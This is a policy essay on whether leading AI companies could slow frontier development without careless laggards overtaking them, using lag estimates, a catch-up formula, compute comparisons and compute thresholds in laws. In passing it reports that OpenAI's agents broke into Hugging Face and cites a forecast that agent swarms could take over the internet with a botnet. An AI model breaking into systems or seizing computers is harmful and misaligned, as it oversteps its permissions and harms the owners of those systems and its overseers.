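A laggard cannot immediately set the pace. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leaders by Raschka's measure. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) noted that Epoch AI's index puts the same model further behind. The model scored 162 on the index and came out on October 23, exactly six months after GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score. Abu Baker concludes that American developers could slow down for a month without risking their lead over China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate.

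The leaders are much closer to one another than to the laggards. In October, Google DeepMind was three points behind Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, or about five weeks at the recent pace of progress. If Anthropic had paused then, OpenAI would have moved ahead with its next improvement, and Google DeepMind could have followed within weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best safety grades after Anthropic's, so the companies with the weakest protections would not have been in the lead for the first few months. The exception would be a careless company close to the frontier, such as xAI if it caught up again.

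The argument that the least careful developer would take over is therefore weak for short pauses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. Those 11 days were about an eighth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on December 3. The argument is stronger for the pause of several years that Karnofsky had in mind, which would be longer than any recent estimate of the lag.

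Anthropic's worry about losing its ability to do safety research would apply even if its rivals were equally careful, because a company that fell behind them could still lose customers, staff and influence. But a developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so it should lose far less from a month's pause than from a year's.

A leader could also pause until a careless rival came close and then resume, even if it hadn't solved every problem. Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead works this way, because it lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. But the leader would give up much of its lead, which it might want later for another pause or for defending against the rival's systems.

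### Proposals to slow down together

Many people at the leading companies would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 signatories include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Another 62 are from Meta and fewer than 20 are from everywhere else, so the petition is not evidence of support among employees of most laggards.

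Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers "may have to pace" AI to give society time to prepare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Karnofsky had rejected this description of the AI industry in February. If some companies want to take the lead, an example of restraint will not persuade them, and they may not prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

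In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

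The danger Amodei describes starts with the leaders, but laggards may pose it later. If his forecast is right and laggards trail by four to eight months, one of them could have equally capable agents 10 to 20 months after the essay. Slowing only the leaders would not remove the later danger unless laggards adopted the safety research done in the meantime or defenders used the time to prepare.

Amodei's plan deals with different groups of rivals in three steps:

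- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. This would have little effect on its speed of development and would help with the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it is not a commitment to slow down.

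*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the speed of development could help a company in that position keep its lead. The safety argument may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason for someone other than the leaders to set the limits.

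Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly answers Williams and Freund, who argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to push harder for regulation. It outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the general pace of progress. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

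Amodei also says a careful company can influence its rivals, the reverse of the effect Anthropic warns the weakest developers can have. He says when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell its rivals so, the rivals become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the careful company is in the lead. It probably works best on companies that compete for the same recruits and customers, so a laggard that gives its weights away to users elsewhere has less reason to follow.

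### How much time leaders could gain

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Whether leaders can gain that much time without being overtaken depends on how far behind their rivals are.

Suppose a laggard advances as fast as the leaders did before they slowed, and would need F months to reach their current level. If the leaders stop, the laggard catches up in F months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in 2F months, by which time they are F months behind their original schedule. Either way, the leaders can delay their work by F months before the laggard catches up. With a lag of four to eight months, they could not take an extra year or two without losing their lead, unless the laggard also slowed down.

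The rival might also slow down if the leaders did, even without an agreement, because some of its progress depends on theirs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the size of today's gap matters less than how large it would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities that Chinese developers build with their own computing power, talent and data from those they get from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers and the use of American models in research.

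The calculation can include this dependence. Let d be the share of the laggard's speed that comes from the leaders' current progress and shrinks in proportion when they slow down. The time the leaders can gain before the laggard catches up is then

F / (1 − d) months.

| Share of speed from the leaders (d) | Extra time if F is 4 months | Extra time if F is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months |
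| 25% | 5.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 32 months |

Nobody has measured d, and the evidence on distillation's share of the gap is inconclusive. The formula is also too optimistic at first, because if leaders slowed their research but kept selling access to models they had already released, a laggard could go on distilling those models for months. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think American companies can do more about it than about the other routes. Blocking distillation before a slowdown would increase F and remove one source of help to laggards during the slowdown.

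Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lag is the wrong measure of the American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that if the two developers had equally capable models, the American one would do research 1.9 times as fast.

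Those figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could therefore halve its research computing and still progress about a third faster than the Chinese one. If Parrack is right, a moderate slowdown would not let a laggard overtake the leaders, and leaders that stopped for too long could regain the lead. He acknowledges that this advantage would matter little if rivals could steal or distil the leaders' models, and suggests using the extra time to improve security.

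Parrack also argues that a slower pace may cause little net delay, because forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If more careful development prevents such setbacks, it would delay the leaders less than a comparison of planned speeds suggests. But his analysis is about competition between countries, and a laggard that never overtakes the leaders can still release a model that helps terrorists.

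### Which laggards the rules reach

Laws could make it easier for leaders to slow down by holding their rivals to the same standards. But the main laws cover developers whose training uses more than a set number of calculations, a threshold that leaders are more likely to exceed than laggards with less computing power.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later stages of training. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies, have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk,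 whatever the developer's revenue.

A rough calculation shows how a capable laggard can stay below the legal limits on training operations that trigger safety rules. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters at a time, and Z.ai pretrained its base on 27 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's limit and about a fifteenth of California's. The later training that produced GLM-5.3 may have raised the total above the EU's limit, but that training would have needed over 14 times as many operations as pretraining for the total to reach California's.

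| Rule | Test | Laggards it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | xAI, and Meta if its newest models are large enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Probably the same |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Meta, xAI and possibly several Chinese developers |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Only those that signed |

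Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, falls between the two limits. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4 well above 10²⁶ operations, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has more than enough revenue to meet the law's threshold. California's law therefore covers xAI, the company that most clearly combines poor safety grades with a position near the frontier.

Fixed computing thresholds miss more models as training becomes more efficient. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such a rule could cover a laggard that stays under the usual threshold by distilling a leader's model, though a regulator would have to prove where the laggard's training data came from.

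People who modify released weights are even harder to regulate. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a model provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Someone who used a tenth of the original's computing power to make an open-weight model much better at hacking would normally not take on those duties.

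Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives the leaders no assurance about DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

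None of these measures requires a developer to slow down when its rivals do. The state and EU laws mainly require developers to assess risks, disclose how they manage them and report serious incidents. These disclosures could still affect a leader's decision, because Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models is careful. A laggard that built a highly capable model but stayed below the laws' thresholds would not have to publish that evidence.
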